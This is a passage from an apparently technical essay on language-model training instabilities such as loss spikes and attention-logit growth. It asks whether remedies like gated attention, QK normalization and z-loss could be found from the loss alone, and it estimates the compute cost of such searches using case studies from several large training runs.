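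It is unclear how AlphaFold's developers came to include the gate. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* lists the network's main innovations, including a new attention design for three-dimensional structure, but the gate isn't among them. It may have come from measurements, trial and error or habit, so it can't count as evidence for either method of discovery. Still, a blind searcher had a working example to copy two years before the Qualcomm paper. The case also shows how easily a component can go unnoticed in another field, since Qiu and colleagues' review of earlier gates leaves AlphaFold out.

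### Adoption in large models

The Qwen team put the gate into Qwen3-Next, a model with 80 billion parameters. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3-Next* announcement says the gate helped eliminate attention sinks and very large activations. But the model's smooth training can't be credited to the gate alone, because the team made several other changes at the same time. They used a different kind of attention in three quarters of the layers and changed how they initialized the routers. They had also noticed that some of the learned scales in the normalization layers grew abnormally large with QK normalization, so they applied weight decay to those scales.

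Raschka notes in *Gated attention* that Qwen3.5 kept the same mixture of layers and that Trinity Large, a 400-billion-parameter model from Arcee AI, uses the gate in every attention layer. Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026) say in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* that they adopted the gate partly for stability, citing the Qwen sweep. They trained Trinity Large on 17 trillion tokens and two smaller models on 10 trillion each, and none of the completed runs had a loss spike. All three models also used QK normalization and a form of sandwich normalization.

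The first attempts to train Trinity Large failed. The routers began to send too many tokens to some experts, and the loss stopped improving. Lowering the learning rate and making two other adjustments helped only for a while. Short of time, the developers then made six changes at once, and the problem disappeared. The gate was not among the six, so it was presumably already in place during the failures. Sirovatka and colleagues ran no ablations to find out which changes mattered. One of the six, the z-loss, initially had no effect because a bug had set its weight to zero.

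Better evidence comes from a later Qwen model with 125 billion parameters. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) describes stress tests at four times the best learning rate, in which the previous design had frequent loss spikes and the new one had none. The new design gates what each layer reads from the residual stream, and a comparison that changed only this gate confirmed that it contributed to the stability. The full training run had no loss spikes either, and the team did not need QK-Clip.

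Both methods also contributed to this newer gate. The team's study of outliers had led to GatedNorm, a small sigmoid gate placed after a normalization layer. Separately, the designers of the new model split the residual stream into four parallel branches and compared ways of reading from them, judging each by loss, benchmark scores, efficiency and stability. The best version had the same formula as GatedNorm, applied to the four branches. The designers already knew about GatedNorm, so this was not an independent discovery, but the ablations had led to the same gate as the study of outliers.

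## Detecting the instabilities on small models

A team that searches by trial and error needs failing runs to test candidate fixes on. If only large models fail, each test requires a large run, and few teams have enough compute to test many candidates. Zoph and colleagues had this problem because their small models rarely diverged. If a small model fails in the same way as a large one, the search takes much less compute. On the same amount of text, training a 10-million-parameter model takes roughly 1/480 of the compute of training a 4.8-billion-parameter one.

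Wortsman and colleagues showed in 2023 that small transformers fail in this way if the learning rate is high enough. Their test needs only the loss, which supports the case for blind search. But they also measured attention logits and gradients, so their study shows what such measurements add to a learning-rate sweep.

### The learning-rate test

The experiments used language models with a few million to 1.2 billion parameters. Each run lasted 100,000 steps and covered 13.1 billion tokens of web text. The learning rate rose to a peak over the first 5,000 steps (warm-up), then gradually fell. Each model size was trained at seven peak rates (0.0003, 0.001, 0.003, 0.01, 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3), both with and without the fix being tested.

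To reduce each set of seven runs to one number, they introduced learning-rate sensitivity. Write $\ell(\eta)$ for the final loss on held-out text at peak rate $\eta$, $\ell_0$ for the loss before training and $\ell^*$ for the lowest of the seven final losses. Then

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{\eta} \big[\min(\ell(\eta),\, \ell_0) - \ell^*\big]$$

Because of the minimum, a diverged run counts as no worse than an untrained model. In an invented example, suppose the untrained loss is 10.4, five runs end at 3.2, 3.1, 3.0, 3.0 and 3.1, and the two with the highest learning rates diverge. The sensitivity is then 2.17. If a fix brings the last two runs down to 3.2 and 3.4, the sensitivity falls to 0.14.

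A model that learned nothing at any learning rate would get a perfect sensitivity score of zero, so Wortsman and colleagues recommend always looking at the full curve of loss against learning rate too. Scores are also not comparable if a change alters what the learning rate means, for example by passing its square root to the optimizer.

### What the loss alone revealed

Larger models diverged at lower learning rates without QK normalization, but with it even the 1.2-billion-parameter model trained successfully at a learning rate of 0.3. The loss curves with and without normalization were indistinguishable up to the rate at which the unmodified model failed. A sweep at ordinary learning rates would therefore have shown no benefit, much as Tao and colleagues found almost no difference in their larger stable runs. Raising the learning rate makes the benefit visible on a small model.

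The z-loss passed the same test. Models with neither the z-loss nor weight decay failed at high learning rates regardless of size, and adding the z-loss prevented this. Weight decay alone also helped the larger models. All these models had QK normalization, so the attention failure did not obscure the result.

The loss also favoured the better version of QK normalization. In the 2023 sweep, normalizing each head separately gave a slightly lower loss than normalizing a whole layer at once. *NCP-ArchPreview* later made the same choice based on measurements of how logits grew under the Muon optimizer. A team that had followed the loss in 2023 would have avoided the logit growth problem without knowing it existed.

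Other comparisons were just as easy to make from the loss. A longer warm-up lowered sensitivity, and adding layers raised sensitivity faster than widening them did. µParam, a set of scaling rules, kept the best learning rate steady as models got wider, as intended, but it didn't lower sensitivity or remove the need for QK normalization at high learning rates.

Stollenwerk and colleagues reused the seven learning rates to compare remedies for output-logit drift. They trained 420 models, half of which used the same weights for input and output tokens. The table gives the learning-rate sensitivity for some of the models with separate weights (lower is better).

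| Version | 16 million parameters | 57 million | 221 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.306 | 0.508 | 0.412 |
| Weight decay | 0.211 | 0.102 | 0.253 |
| z-loss | 0.054 | 0.235 | 0.109 |
| Soft-capping | 0.032 | 0.035 | 0.073 |
| Subtracting the average output weight | 0.028 | 0.041 | 0.061 |

Weight decay beat the z-loss at 57 million parameters but did worse at the other four sizes, so their ranking is not reliable. Some runs with the z-loss diverged at the highest learning rates, and Stollenwerk and colleagues note that this also happened in the 2023 study. Whether a run diverges depends partly on chance, so a blind searcher who tested only one size could have picked the wrong remedy.

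Researchers also use the test to judge new designs. *Stabilizing Transformer Training Through Consensus* (2026) proposes a replacement for attention and reports that it tolerates a wider range of learning rates on text, DNA and proteins.

The test did not come from a blind search, however. Justin Gilmer, whose unpublished study was the basis for Google's use of QK normalization, suggested plotting loss against learning rate for different model sizes. He also ran the first experiments that reproduced growing attention logits in small models. A blind team could probably have thought of raising the learning rate, because engineers already knew that high rates cause divergence. Zhai's group at Apple had also doubled the rate to provoke failures in smaller models. But a blind team would have had more trouble knowing whether the failures it provoked matched the ones in large models.

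### Was it the same failure?

Attention logits provide the evidence that small and large models fail for the same reason. Wortsman and colleagues compared two models that differed about a thousandfold in size. In both, the attention logits became very large when the loss diverged, as they had in Google's 8-billion-parameter image model. QK normalization prevented both the logit growth and the divergence.

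QK normalization rescues runs that fail for different reasons. This weakens an argument that a team without access to the logits could have made, that small and large models probably have the same problem if the same fix rescues both. Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, made 540-million-parameter models diverge either by training them on clean data at a high learning rate or by training them at a lower rate on text with random tokens inserted throughout. They matched the two groups so that both diverged about equally often, and ran every setting with 20 random seeds.

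The loss diverged both in runs with high learning rates and in runs with noisy data, but the attention logits differed. At step 1,000, the largest logit was above about 4,000 in every high-learning-rate run that diverged. In the noisy-data runs, divergences appeared once the largest logit passed about 1,800, and it never reached 4,000. QK normalization prevented every divergence caused by noise, even when 70% of the tokens were random and all 20 unmodified runs had diverged.

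Knowing the cause still mattered because it pointed to a better remedy, which was to train on cleaner text. Clean data gave a lower final loss than noisy data. A blind team could have found the same remedy if it had suspected the data.

### Forecasting a failure

Wortsman and colleagues also used the logits to predict a divergence. They recorded the largest attention logit in the first layer at step 2,000 of each run and noticed that every run where it exceeded 10,000 diverged. For each learning rate, they fitted a quadratic curve of this logit against model size. At a rate of 0.01, the curve put the logit above 10,000 for a 4.8-billion-parameter model without QK normalization. When they then trained that model, it diverged, and its largest logit was close to the predicted value.

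A sweep that tracked only the loss would have given a vaguer warning. It would have shown that larger models fail at lower learning rates, so a team could have expected trouble at 0.01 eventually. But neighbouring learning rates in the sweep differ by a factor of about three, which is too coarse to show whether the next model size would fail. The logits made it possible to predict this before anyone trained the larger model. Even so, the prediction probably saved only a modest amount of compute. The unstable runs diverged fairly soon after step 2,000, so a team that tried the larger model would have lost only a small part of a 100,000-step run.

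The threshold of 10,000 is not universal either. Zhang and colleagues found a threshold of 4,000, probably because of their shorter warm-up and earlier measurement. The 7-billion-parameter model in *MUON-RT* trained normally with a largest logit of about 4,800, which is above that lower threshold. Each team would have to calibrate the threshold on its own failing runs, and would need the loss to tell which runs had failed.

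Wortsman and colleagues also tested whether large logits do harm by themselves. They rescaled the queries and keys of a 10-million-parameter model to hold its largest attention logit near a chosen value. The loss got worse once that logit reached about 1,000. At 10,000, the model did worse than a version with no attention or feed-forward layers, which can use only the current token to predict the next one. A sweep that tracked only loss could not have included this experiment, because setting the logits requires knowing their values. The experiment supports the diagnosis and shows that a team could have used one small model to find roughly where large logits become harmful. But it did not produce a new fix, because QK normalization was already available.

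### Shrinking gradients and Adam's epsilon

The internal measurements also revealed a problem that nobody had set out to reproduce. Adam updates each weight by the learning rate times

$$\Delta = \frac{v}{\sqrt{u} + \epsilon}$$

where $v$ is a running average of the weight's gradient and $u$ is a running average of the squared gradient. The small constant $\epsilon$, usually $10^{-8}$, prevents division by zero. Dividing by $\sqrt{u}$ is supposed to make the update independent of the gradient's overall size. If $v$ and $\sqrt{u}$ are both $10^{-6}$, $\Delta$ is 0.99 and $\epsilon$ hardly matters. If both are $10^{-8}$, $\Delta$ is only 0.5, and at $10^{-9}$ it is 0.09. The weight then almost stops learning.

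Wortsman and colleagues plotted typical gradient sizes against model size and learning rate, looking for trends that might cause trouble later. Gradients shrank as either increased, and were about $10^{-8}$ in the largest model at the highest learning rate. This is probably because the activations leaving the last layer grow, and the final normalization divides the gradient by their size.

They then trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model at a learning rate of 0.3 with three values of $\epsilon$. Lowering $\epsilon$ to $10^{-15}$ reduced the loss and prevented the gradients from collapsing, while raising it to $10^{-6}$ made the run diverge.

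A blind sweep could in principle have found this fix, because $\epsilon$ is an ordinary setting and the improvement was visible in the loss, but only if it tested $\epsilon$ on a large model at a high learning rate. Orvieto and Gower (2025), in *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce*, varied $\epsilon$ in a 160-million-parameter model at a well-tuned learning rate. Perplexity stayed between 21.56 and 21.91 for every value tested from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-15}$, and only $10^{-3}$ was clearly worse, at 23.34. They reasonably concluded that $\epsilon$ was not crucial in their setup. *A Self-Generated Floor on Adam's ε* (2026) likewise finds no benefit from going below $10^{-8}$ in small, high-precision test problems. A team that chose its settings from small runs like these would not have changed $\epsilon$.

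This is the strongest case for inspection in the small-scale study, because the gradients showed a trend before it affected small models' loss. Its practical importance is less certain, since 0.3 is a far higher learning rate than developers normally use.

Later work suggests that theory could have predicted the problem without any measurement of gradients. Everett, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers*, trained models with up to 26.8 billion parameters under four schemes for scaling weights and learning rates with width. Theory predicted that the mean-field scheme would suffer most from a fixed $\epsilon$. If a model becomes 16 times wider, gradients in its hidden layers should shrink 4-fold under the standard scheme but 64-fold under the mean-field one. *Don't be lazy* (2025) also uses theory to derive a rule for lowering $\epsilon$ as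 models become wider and deeper.

The other way to detect the $\epsilon$ problem was through the loss at large scale. Above 2 billion parameters, learning-rate settings tuned on a smaller mean-field model stopped working well, and correcting the $\epsilon$ problem helped. The loss showed that something was wrong but did not identify $\epsilon$ as the cause. Everett and colleagues already knew to check $\epsilon$ because several of them had worked on the 2023 study. They then proposed a version of Adam without $\epsilon$.

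*2 OLMo 2 Furious* describes a milder version of the problem. Some popular training programs set $\epsilon$ to $10^{-5}$, and lowering it to $10^{-8}$ made the gradient settle sooner and the loss fall faster. Either measurement alone would have justified the change.

### What the small tests can miss

A small model can be stable in a short training run and still fail in a longer one. Chen and colleagues saw late failures in 404-million-parameter models when they swept the same seven learning rates as Wortsman and colleagues' 2023 study but trained on 96 billion tokens, about seven times as many. Wortsman and colleagues had found that halving or doubling the number of steps made little difference to learning-rate sensitivity. Their models used the z-loss by default, which may explain why longer training exposed no new failure.

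Sequence length also affects stability. The 2023 study used sequences of only 512 tokens. Hajra (2025), in *Dense Local Dependencies Induce Attention-Logit Explosion and Training Instability*, trained GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model, at an ordinary peak learning rate of 0.0006. In bfloat16, training was stable with 512-token sequences but diverged with sequences of about 2,000 and 8,000 tokens, even though each batch contained the same total number of tokens. Attention logits grew more with longer sequences and less with wider heads. Training in 32-bit precision was much more stable.

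Hajra argues that many tokens depend on their immediate neighbours, which requires a different attention pattern at each position. A head with 64-entry queries and keys produces a score matrix of rank at most 64, so it can only approximate thousands of such patterns, and it needs larger scores to do so. Even if this explanation is wrong, the experiment gives blind searchers another way to provoke a failure with little compute. It also shows that a model that passes a sweep on short sequences could fail on long ones.

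Low-precision arithmetic requires a different test on small models. For *Characterization and Mitigation of Training Instabilities in Microscaling Formats*, Su, Kwun and colleagues (2025) trained nearly a thousand language models with 20 million to 1.7 billion parameters. They used 6-bit and 8-bit number formats in which each block of 32 values shares one scale. Failures occurred mainly in the larger models that trained for longer, and those runs did not recover. The comparison runs in bfloat16 all converged.

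To find the cause, Su and colleagues built a much simpler network that learned to imitate another network on random inputs. They trained it twice from the same starting point, once in 32-bit arithmetic and once in low precision. At learning rates up to 0.0001, every format was stable. At 0.0005, two 32-bit runs and six 8-bit runs became unstable, and at 0.001 all formats had failures. A high learning rate could cause failures by itself, so a team that only raised the rate might have missed the separate effect of the number format.

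Su and colleagues used measurements to trace that effect mostly to the learned scales in the normalization layers. These scales were often so similar that a whole block rounded to the same number, which distorted the gradient. Two changes stabilized the language models: keeping activations in higher precision, and using low precision only in the forward pass, before the gradient calculation. A blind team could have tried both, because there are only a few places to raise the precision. The simple network let Su and colleagues investigate the cause without training a language model for each experiment.

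Chance makes all these tests less reliable. Zhang and colleagues show four runs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model with the same settings and 15% noise, two of which diverged. With one run per setting, a useless change could appear to save a run that would have survived anyway. Using twenty seeds, as they did, reduces that risk but takes twenty times the compute. An early measurement such as the largest attention logit can show that a setting is risky even if one run survives.

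The biggest gap in the small-model evidence concerns loss spikes. Wortsman and colleagues studied slow divergence and deliberately left out sudden spikes that recover, which still occur in large runs. *K2-Horizon*, whose largest model has 375 billion parameters, reports spikes late in training and suggests that holding the learning rate at its peak may have caused them. Chen and colleagues provoked sudden spikes in small models with high learning rates, but warn that their results may not fully apply to spikes that arise naturally in larger models. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) lists the cause of spikes in large runs as an open problem. Until researchers know that cause, neither a low loss nor well-behaved logits in a small model can rule out spikes in a large one.

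## What a sweep costs when it sees only the loss

Small failing models make each test cheaper, but the cost of a whole search also depends on how many changes a team tries and how often it repeats each test. If a team tries $K$ candidates, trains each one from $S$ random seeds, and spends $C$ arithmetic operations on each run, then

$$\text{cost of the search} = K \times S \times C$$

Internal measurements save compute only if they reduce one of these three numbers.

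### How many candidates

Past attempts to improve the transformer give a rough idea of $K$. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Fedus and colleagues (2021) rebuilt dozens of published changes in one 223-million-parameter model and trained each version on about 34 billion tokens. Only 15 of the 51 variants in their main results reached a lower final loss than the unmodified model. Eight of those had more parameters than the original, and five of the other seven were versions of one small change to the feed-forward layers. Coding mistakes probably don't explain the failures, because the team asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check its code, and all six who replied confirmed it was correct.

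Five years later the success rate had hardly changed. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu et al., 2026) tested 19 newer changes on a 1.2-billion-parameter model and compared average accuracy on 12 benchmarks. Six beat the unmodified model by more than two standard deviations. But with 19 tests at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is $1 - 0.95^{19}$, or 62%. Two of the six remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and one of those diverged at 3 billion parameters with all three seeds.

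Both studies suggest that about one change in ten is worth having. At that rate, a team picking candidates at random would need 22 to have a 90% chance of including a good one.

That figure is only a rough guide, because most of these changes were meant to improve quality, not stability. Stability alone is easier to get, as Zoph and colleagues found when they compared remedies, though all but one of the remedies lowered quality. A team would also choose its candidates with some thought, but it would have more than architectural changes to choose from. Twenty candidates is a reasonable working estimate.

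The number of options to test grows much faster if changes have to work together. Ten on-or-off changes give 45 pairs and 1,024 combinations. Li, Rothermel and colleagues (2026), in *Slicing and Dicing*, trained more than 2,000 models to settle a few questions about mixture-of-experts layers, such as the best number and size of experts. When they allowed experts of different sizes in the same layer, they limited each layer to two sizes because the number of combinations grew so quickly.

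Each change may also need its own settings. Narang and colleagues tried 25 configurations of the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. Only two beat their first attempt, and the best loss, 2.265, was still worse than the ordinary transformer's 2.182.

Combinations matter less for these fixes because QK normalization, the z-loss, soft-capping and gated attention each work alone. A team can test them one at a time, so each new idea adds one candidate instead of doubling the list. This shortcut can miss a change that helps only in certain conditions. In Li and colleagues' experiments, for example, one method of balancing load between experts made little difference with up to 128 experts but did harm with many more.

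### How many repeats

Because divergence depends partly on chance, one stable run is weak evidence that a fix works. One in three of Zoph and colleagues' unmodified runs failed. At that rate, a fix that did nothing would still produce three stable runs in a row with probability $(2/3)^3$, or 30%. To bring this below 5%, a team needs eight stable runs in a row, since $(2/3)^7$ is 5.9% and $(2/3)^8$ is 3.9%.

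Rarer failures need many more repeats:

| Share of unmodified runs that fail | Stable runs in a row needed |
|---|---|
| 9 in 10 | 2 |
| 1 in 2 | 5 |
| 1 in 3 | 8 |
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |

These figures assume that the team knows the failure rate. In practice it has to estimate the rate from a few runs, which weakens the evidence further. Zoph and colleagues had three stable runs out of three for each remedy and four out of six for the unmodified model. Suppose a remedy did nothing, so that the two failures could have fallen anywhere among the nine runs. The chance that both would fall among the six unmodified runs is

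$$\frac{6}{9} \times \frac{5}{8} \approx 0.42$$

This p-value comes from Fisher's exact test and is far above the usual threshold of 0.05. Pooling the six remedies gives 18 stable runs out of 18 and lowers the p-value to about 0.05. The data are therefore at best fair evidence that some of the remedies work, and they provide little evidence of which ones.

Testing many candidates further increases the number of stable runs each one needs. With twenty candidates and a one-in-three failure rate, each would need 15 stable runs, or 300 runs in all, to keep the overall chance of a false success below 5%. A sensible team would search in stages. If two of the twenty candidates work, three runs each would eliminate about 13 of the 18 that don't. Another 12 runs for each of the remaining seven would bring the total to about 144.

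Deliberately raising the failure rate helps even more. Every unmodified run diverged at the highest noise level that Zhang and colleagues tested, so one or two stable runs with a fix would be convincing evidence that it works, provided that the provoked failure matches the real one.

Differences in loss usually take fewer repeats than differences in stability, because every completed run gives a number and not just a yes or no. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference $\delta$ when seeds vary with standard deviation $\sigma$, a team needs roughly

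$$S \approx 16 \left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

runs of each version. Seeds often vary little. Li and colleagues found almost no variation in loss across five seeds, and the standard deviation for Narang and colleagues' unmodified model was 0.005. The drop in perplexity from the best gate in the study by Qiu and colleagues amounts to 0.045 in loss. If seeds varied by 0.005 there too, one run of each version was enough.

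The router z-loss improved the loss by only 0.014, and results in that study varied by 0.02 between seeds, so confirming the improvement would take about 32 runs of each version. Similarly, QK normalization lowered the loss by 0.012 in Zhao and colleagues' stable 1.2-billion-parameter runs, but the unmodified model's loss differed by 0.015 between two makes of processor.

### What a logit adds to the same runs

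A continuous internal measurement can also provide more information from each run, including runs that don't diverge. Suppose Zoph and colleagues had recorded the largest router logit in each of their nine runs, and the three treated runs had the three lowest values. If the remedy had no effect on the logits, the chance of that result would be 1 in 84, or about 1.2%. The corresponding chance was 42% when the only outcome was whether each run diverged.

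The team could also stop sooner. Zhang and colleagues measured the largest attention logit at step 1,000 of 20,000, so a test based on it would need only 5% of each run. Their threshold applies to a configuration (a set of training settings), not a single run. When a configuration's largest logits exceeded the threshold, at least one of its 20 seeds diverged, though others might survive. This is more useful to a team choosing settings than knowing whether one particular run survived.

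However, a fix can reduce the logit without preventing the failure. The warning level also depends on the cause, since noisy data and high learning rates had different thresholds. *Spectral Alignment as Predictor of Loss Explosion in Neural Network Training* (2025) objects more broadly that a rising value can mean either healthy learning or approaching divergence, and that the signal often becomes clear only when the failure is already serious.

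In Zhao and colleagues' runs at 3 billion parameters, three modifications diverged, but the size of the gradient was abnormal beforehand in only two of them. With one, it climbed from 27 to 1,578 over 1,800 steps. With another, it had peaks above 100 for about 3,000 steps before the end. The third, HybridNorm, had passed every test at 1.2 billion parameters. Its gradient stayed at 0.18 to 0.19, the same as in a healthy run, and then two of its three runs failed with no warning in a log that recorded every hundredth step. Zhao and colleagues attribute the failure to activations that grow from layer to layer, so measuring each layer's activations might have caught it.

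Some measurements mean little without a healthy run for comparison. Huang and colleagues tracked how many directions a weight update spreads over, but healthy updates can also be concentrated in a few directions. In the run with the worst deliberate fault, this number was 51% of the healthy run's at step 15,000. The same statistic for the weights was 96% of the healthy run's, so a team monitoring weights instead of updates would have seen almost no difference. A sweep usually includes an unmodified run that can serve as the reference, unless that run is failing too.

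### What one run costs

A standard rule for the compute of a training run is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. For each token, every weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition on the way forward. The gradient calculation takes about twice as many operations again, which makes six in total. In a mixture-of-experts model, only the parameters active for a given token count. The rule leaves out the calculation of the attention scores, which grows with the square of the text length, so it underestimates the cost for long texts.

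Each of Qiu and colleagues' main variants had 2.54 billion active parameters and trained on 400 billion tokens, which takes

$$6 \times (2.54 \times 10^9) \times (4 \times 10^{11}) \approx 6.1 \times 10^{21}$$

operations. Thirty such runs take about $1.8 \times 10^{23}$. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on 6.4 trillion tokens takes $1.2 \times 10^{24}$, so the whole sweep would use about 15% as much compute as that single run. This is a lot for a university and affordable for a company that trains such models regularly. It is also a rough figure, because some of the team's 30-odd variants were smaller models without experts.

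It took more compute to see the effect on loss spikes than the effect on quality. Qiu and colleagues noticed the effect on spikes in two long 1.7-billion-parameter runs, which used about as much compute as 12 of the main variants.

Logging takes very little compute by comparison. Once the squared key lengths are available, the key-length statistic in *On the Invariants of Softmax Attention* needs only one maximum and one sum per head each time the team logs it. Computing those lengths for every token would add less than a thousandth of a percent to the training compute, even if Qiu and colleagues' model had 100 layers. Logging the largest attention logit takes more compute. At SandAI's upper figure, a 3.5% slowdown, logging it throughout all thirty runs would add about as much time as training one extra variant.

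If logging the logits lets a team drop even two of thirty candidates, it saves at least as much compute as it uses. This comparison leaves out the time researchers spend deciding what to measure, modifying the program and interpreting the numbers. A wrong interpretation can also add candidates to the list.

### Cheap searches and expensive ones

The table combines the three factors. The small model has 540 million parameters and is trained on 5.2 billion tokens, the size Zhang and colleagues used. Each candidate gets the number of runs needed to test it at the 5% level, except in the gated-attention sweep, which compared quality using one run per candidate.

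| Search | Candidates | Runs each | Total operations | Equivalent 32-billion-parameter runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model that fails 9 times in 10 | 20 | 2 | $6.7 \times 10^{20}$ | 0.0005 |
| Small model that fails 1 time in 3 | 20 | 8 | $2.7 \times 10^{21}$ | 0.002 |
| Gated-attention sweep | 30 | 1 | $1.8 \times 10^{23}$ | 0.15 |
| 32-billion-parameter model that fails 1 time in 10, near the end | 20 | 29 | $7.1 \times 10^{26}$ | 580 |

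Blind search needs the least extra compute when the fix also lowers the ordinary loss. A team doesn't need a failing run to find such a fix, or even an interest in stability, because the lower loss shows up in the sweeps that developers already run to improve quality. Gated attention is the clearest example. The compute used to discover it arguably shouldn't be counted toward finding a stability fix, since the Qwen team would have used it anyway.

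QK normalization is a less clear case, because its effect on the loss varied between experiments. Zhao and colleagues found no significant benefit at 1.2 billion parameters after correcting for multiple tests, but in single runs at 3 billion it had the second-highest accuracy of the ten versions that finished. In the same study, attention scores almost never reached the soft-capping limit of 50, so a team would need failing runs to see the benefit of soft-capping.

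A fix that helps only failing runs still takes little compute to find if a small model fails often and early. The search can also be practical when only larger models fail, as long as they fail early. HybridNorm diverged within 3,500 of 44,000 steps at 3 billion parameters, so each failing run used at most 8% of its planned compute.

A sweep takes the most compute when the failure is rare, comes late and appears only at full scale. No laboratory would train a 32-billion-parameter model 580 times to fix it. The team could instead start each test from a checkpoint saved shortly before the failure. If each test covered the last 2% of training, testing twenty candidates once each would use 40% of the compute of a full run. But some spikes disappear on a replay, as PaLM's developers found, and a fault that has built up in the weights over months may need a fix applied from the start of training.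 For such failures, a team without internal measurements could not rely on short restarts, and an adequate sweep would take too much compute.

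## Searches that worked from the loss: failing runs and automated research

The arithmetic of sweeps implies that blind search should find a stability fix with little compute when a failure comes early and often, and should struggle when the failure is rare and late. We can check that estimate against real searches, where people and programs had little more than the loss to go on. Some of the searchers were engineers trying to rescue an expensive run. Others were automated programs, now usually AI agents that run hundreds of experiments on their own. How much we can learn about blind search from each search depends on where its candidate fixes came from and whether anyone measured the inside of the network.

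### Restarting instead of fixing

PaLM's developers saw about 20 loss spikes while training their 540-billion-parameter model in 2022, although they were already clipping gradients and using the z-loss. The smaller PaLM models had none, and the large one was too expensive for experiments on the cause. So the team restarted about 100 steps before each spike and skipped some data. Twenty such restarts repeat only about 2,000 steps, less than 1% of the run, which leaves a team little reason to look for the cause.

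Four years later, *K2-Horizon* still relied on restarts. While the 375-billion-parameter model trained, a program checked the last 35 minutes of losses every half hour and read nothing else. If the loss stayed above 0.97 for ten steps in a row and passed 1.2 at least once, the program restarted the run from the last checkpoint before the trouble. The run went back beyond its latest checkpoint 40 times, and 35 of those rollbacks followed a loss spike. The largest rollback discarded 4,217 steps, or about 0.9% of pre-training.

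Restarts did not always work the first time. Near step 199,555 the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The run resumed from step 199,500, but five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538 spiked again within a few steps. Going back to step 196,000 got the run past that point, but new spikes appeared about a thousand steps later. The run then resumed from the same checkpoint more than forty times before a slightly earlier one got it through. The fault was probably already in the weights or optimizer state at the later checkpoints, since restarting from earlier ones helped.

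The K2 team also tested whether the size of the gradient could predict a spike, and found that it could only in the last ten steps beforehand. In those steps, an increase of one standard deviation in the logarithm of the gradient's size nearly doubled the odds of a spike, though the increase may have been the start of the spike itself. Increases 11 to 100 steps before a spike did not predict it. For this failure, then, a team that logged the gradient would have learned hardly more than it could from the loss alone.

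One comparison within the K2 family suggests that an architectural change could have reduced the number of spikes. The 36-billion-parameter model, the only one with gated attention, had 30 spikes in the training that produced its final weights. A 3.7-billion-parameter model trained on the same batches in the same order had 225. But the larger model was also a mixture-of-experts model with an unusual kind of attention, so the gate may explain little of the difference.

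PaLM's developers and the K2 team both finished their models without finding the cause of their spikes. This partly supports the case for blind methods, because restarting based on the loss alone was enough to save the runs. But it isn't evidence that the same teams would have found QK normalization or gated attention, because restarting doesn't test any change to the network.

### Marin 32B: five remedies, then QK normalization

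Marin 32B's developers tested changes and published their attempts in order. In 2025, they trained the 32-billion-parameter model with a design copied from Meta's Llama models, without QK normalization. They used z-loss from the start. The loss kept falling for about 70,000 steps, but it spiked far more often than in their earlier 8-billion-parameter model.

The first remedies came from measurements of the optimizer. According to Marin's retrospective on the run, loss spikes usually followed a large gradient. Typical gradients were about 0.2, while the clipping limit was 1.0, so at around step 56,400 the team lowered the limit to 0.2. The spikes continued. The team then noticed that the weight updates became unusually large even before the gradients did. From about step 72,200, it clipped any update more than two standard deviations above the recent average. It also began skipping such updates,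 on a tip from a developer of OLMo, another open model. These filters may have made the spikes milder but did not stop them.

A spike occurred at step 80,000, and the loss did not fully recover. The team rebuilt the optimizer's stored averages from the last good checkpoint, and the gradients were steadier for a few thousand steps before the spikes returned. The team also replaced Adam with Muon. That run looked better at first, but then its loss began to climb.

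Finally the team added QK normalization. It kept the weights from step 80,000 and raised the learning rate again over 1,000 steps. The loss jumped because the attention layers had learned to work without normalization, then recovered. The recovery took 6.5 billion tokens according to an earlier post by Marin and about 10 billion according to the retrospective, which is between 190 and 300 steps at 33.6 million tokens per batch. The spikes stopped, and the run continued for another 80,000 steps before its final phase.

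The evidence that QK normalization stopped the spikes is fairly good. No control run used the same restart without normalization, but the run with the rebuilt optimizer was close to such a control, and its spikes returned within a few thousand steps.

This case is a much less clean test of blind search. The team monitored the sizes of gradients and updates throughout, so the case belongs in the routine-monitoring scenario. The team also did not discover the fix. It already knew from reports by the OLMo team and Google DeepMind that QK normalization gave large models more protection against spikes, but had left it out because the 8-billion-parameter model and a trial run at 70 billion had both trained smoothly without it. In the earlier post, the team wrote, "We just thought it wasn't a **necessary** idea, not for us."

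The five remedies that failed are more informative than the one that worked. All five acted on the gradients, the updates or the optimizer, which the team was also measuring, and none changed the architecture. Large updates did come before the spikes, so the measurements were a valid warning, but they showed where the failure became visible, not where a change would prevent it. The team concluded only by elimination that the attention layers were at fault. Someone who had never heard of QK normalization could have tried the same five remedies and had no obvious sixth to try.

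The run covered about 23,600 steps, or 0.8 trillion tokens, between the tighter gradient clipping and the switch to QK normalization. This long delay did limited damage because the team kept the weights from those steps. The team mainly lost the short diagnostic runs, some progress because of the spikes, and a good deal of the engineers' time.

Marin's 8-billion-parameter model diverged late in training, when the learning rate was already low, and the team saw the weights of the output layer growing. Adding a small z-loss stopped the growth. In this case the measurement did identify the right layer, and, as with QK normalization, a fix had already been published.

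### Evolutionary searches in 2019 and 2021

In principle, automated search keeps an engineer's habits from shaping which designs are tried. In *The Evolved Transformer* (2019), David So and colleagues at Google used an evolutionary search. Their program trained many variants of the transformer on English-to-German translation, kept those that predicted the translations best, and altered them to make the next generation. The winning design added convolutions, which mix neighbouring tokens, and gated linear units, which multiply one signal by a gate computed from another. Narang and colleagues later rebuilt it in their common test model, where it did not beat the ordinary transformer.

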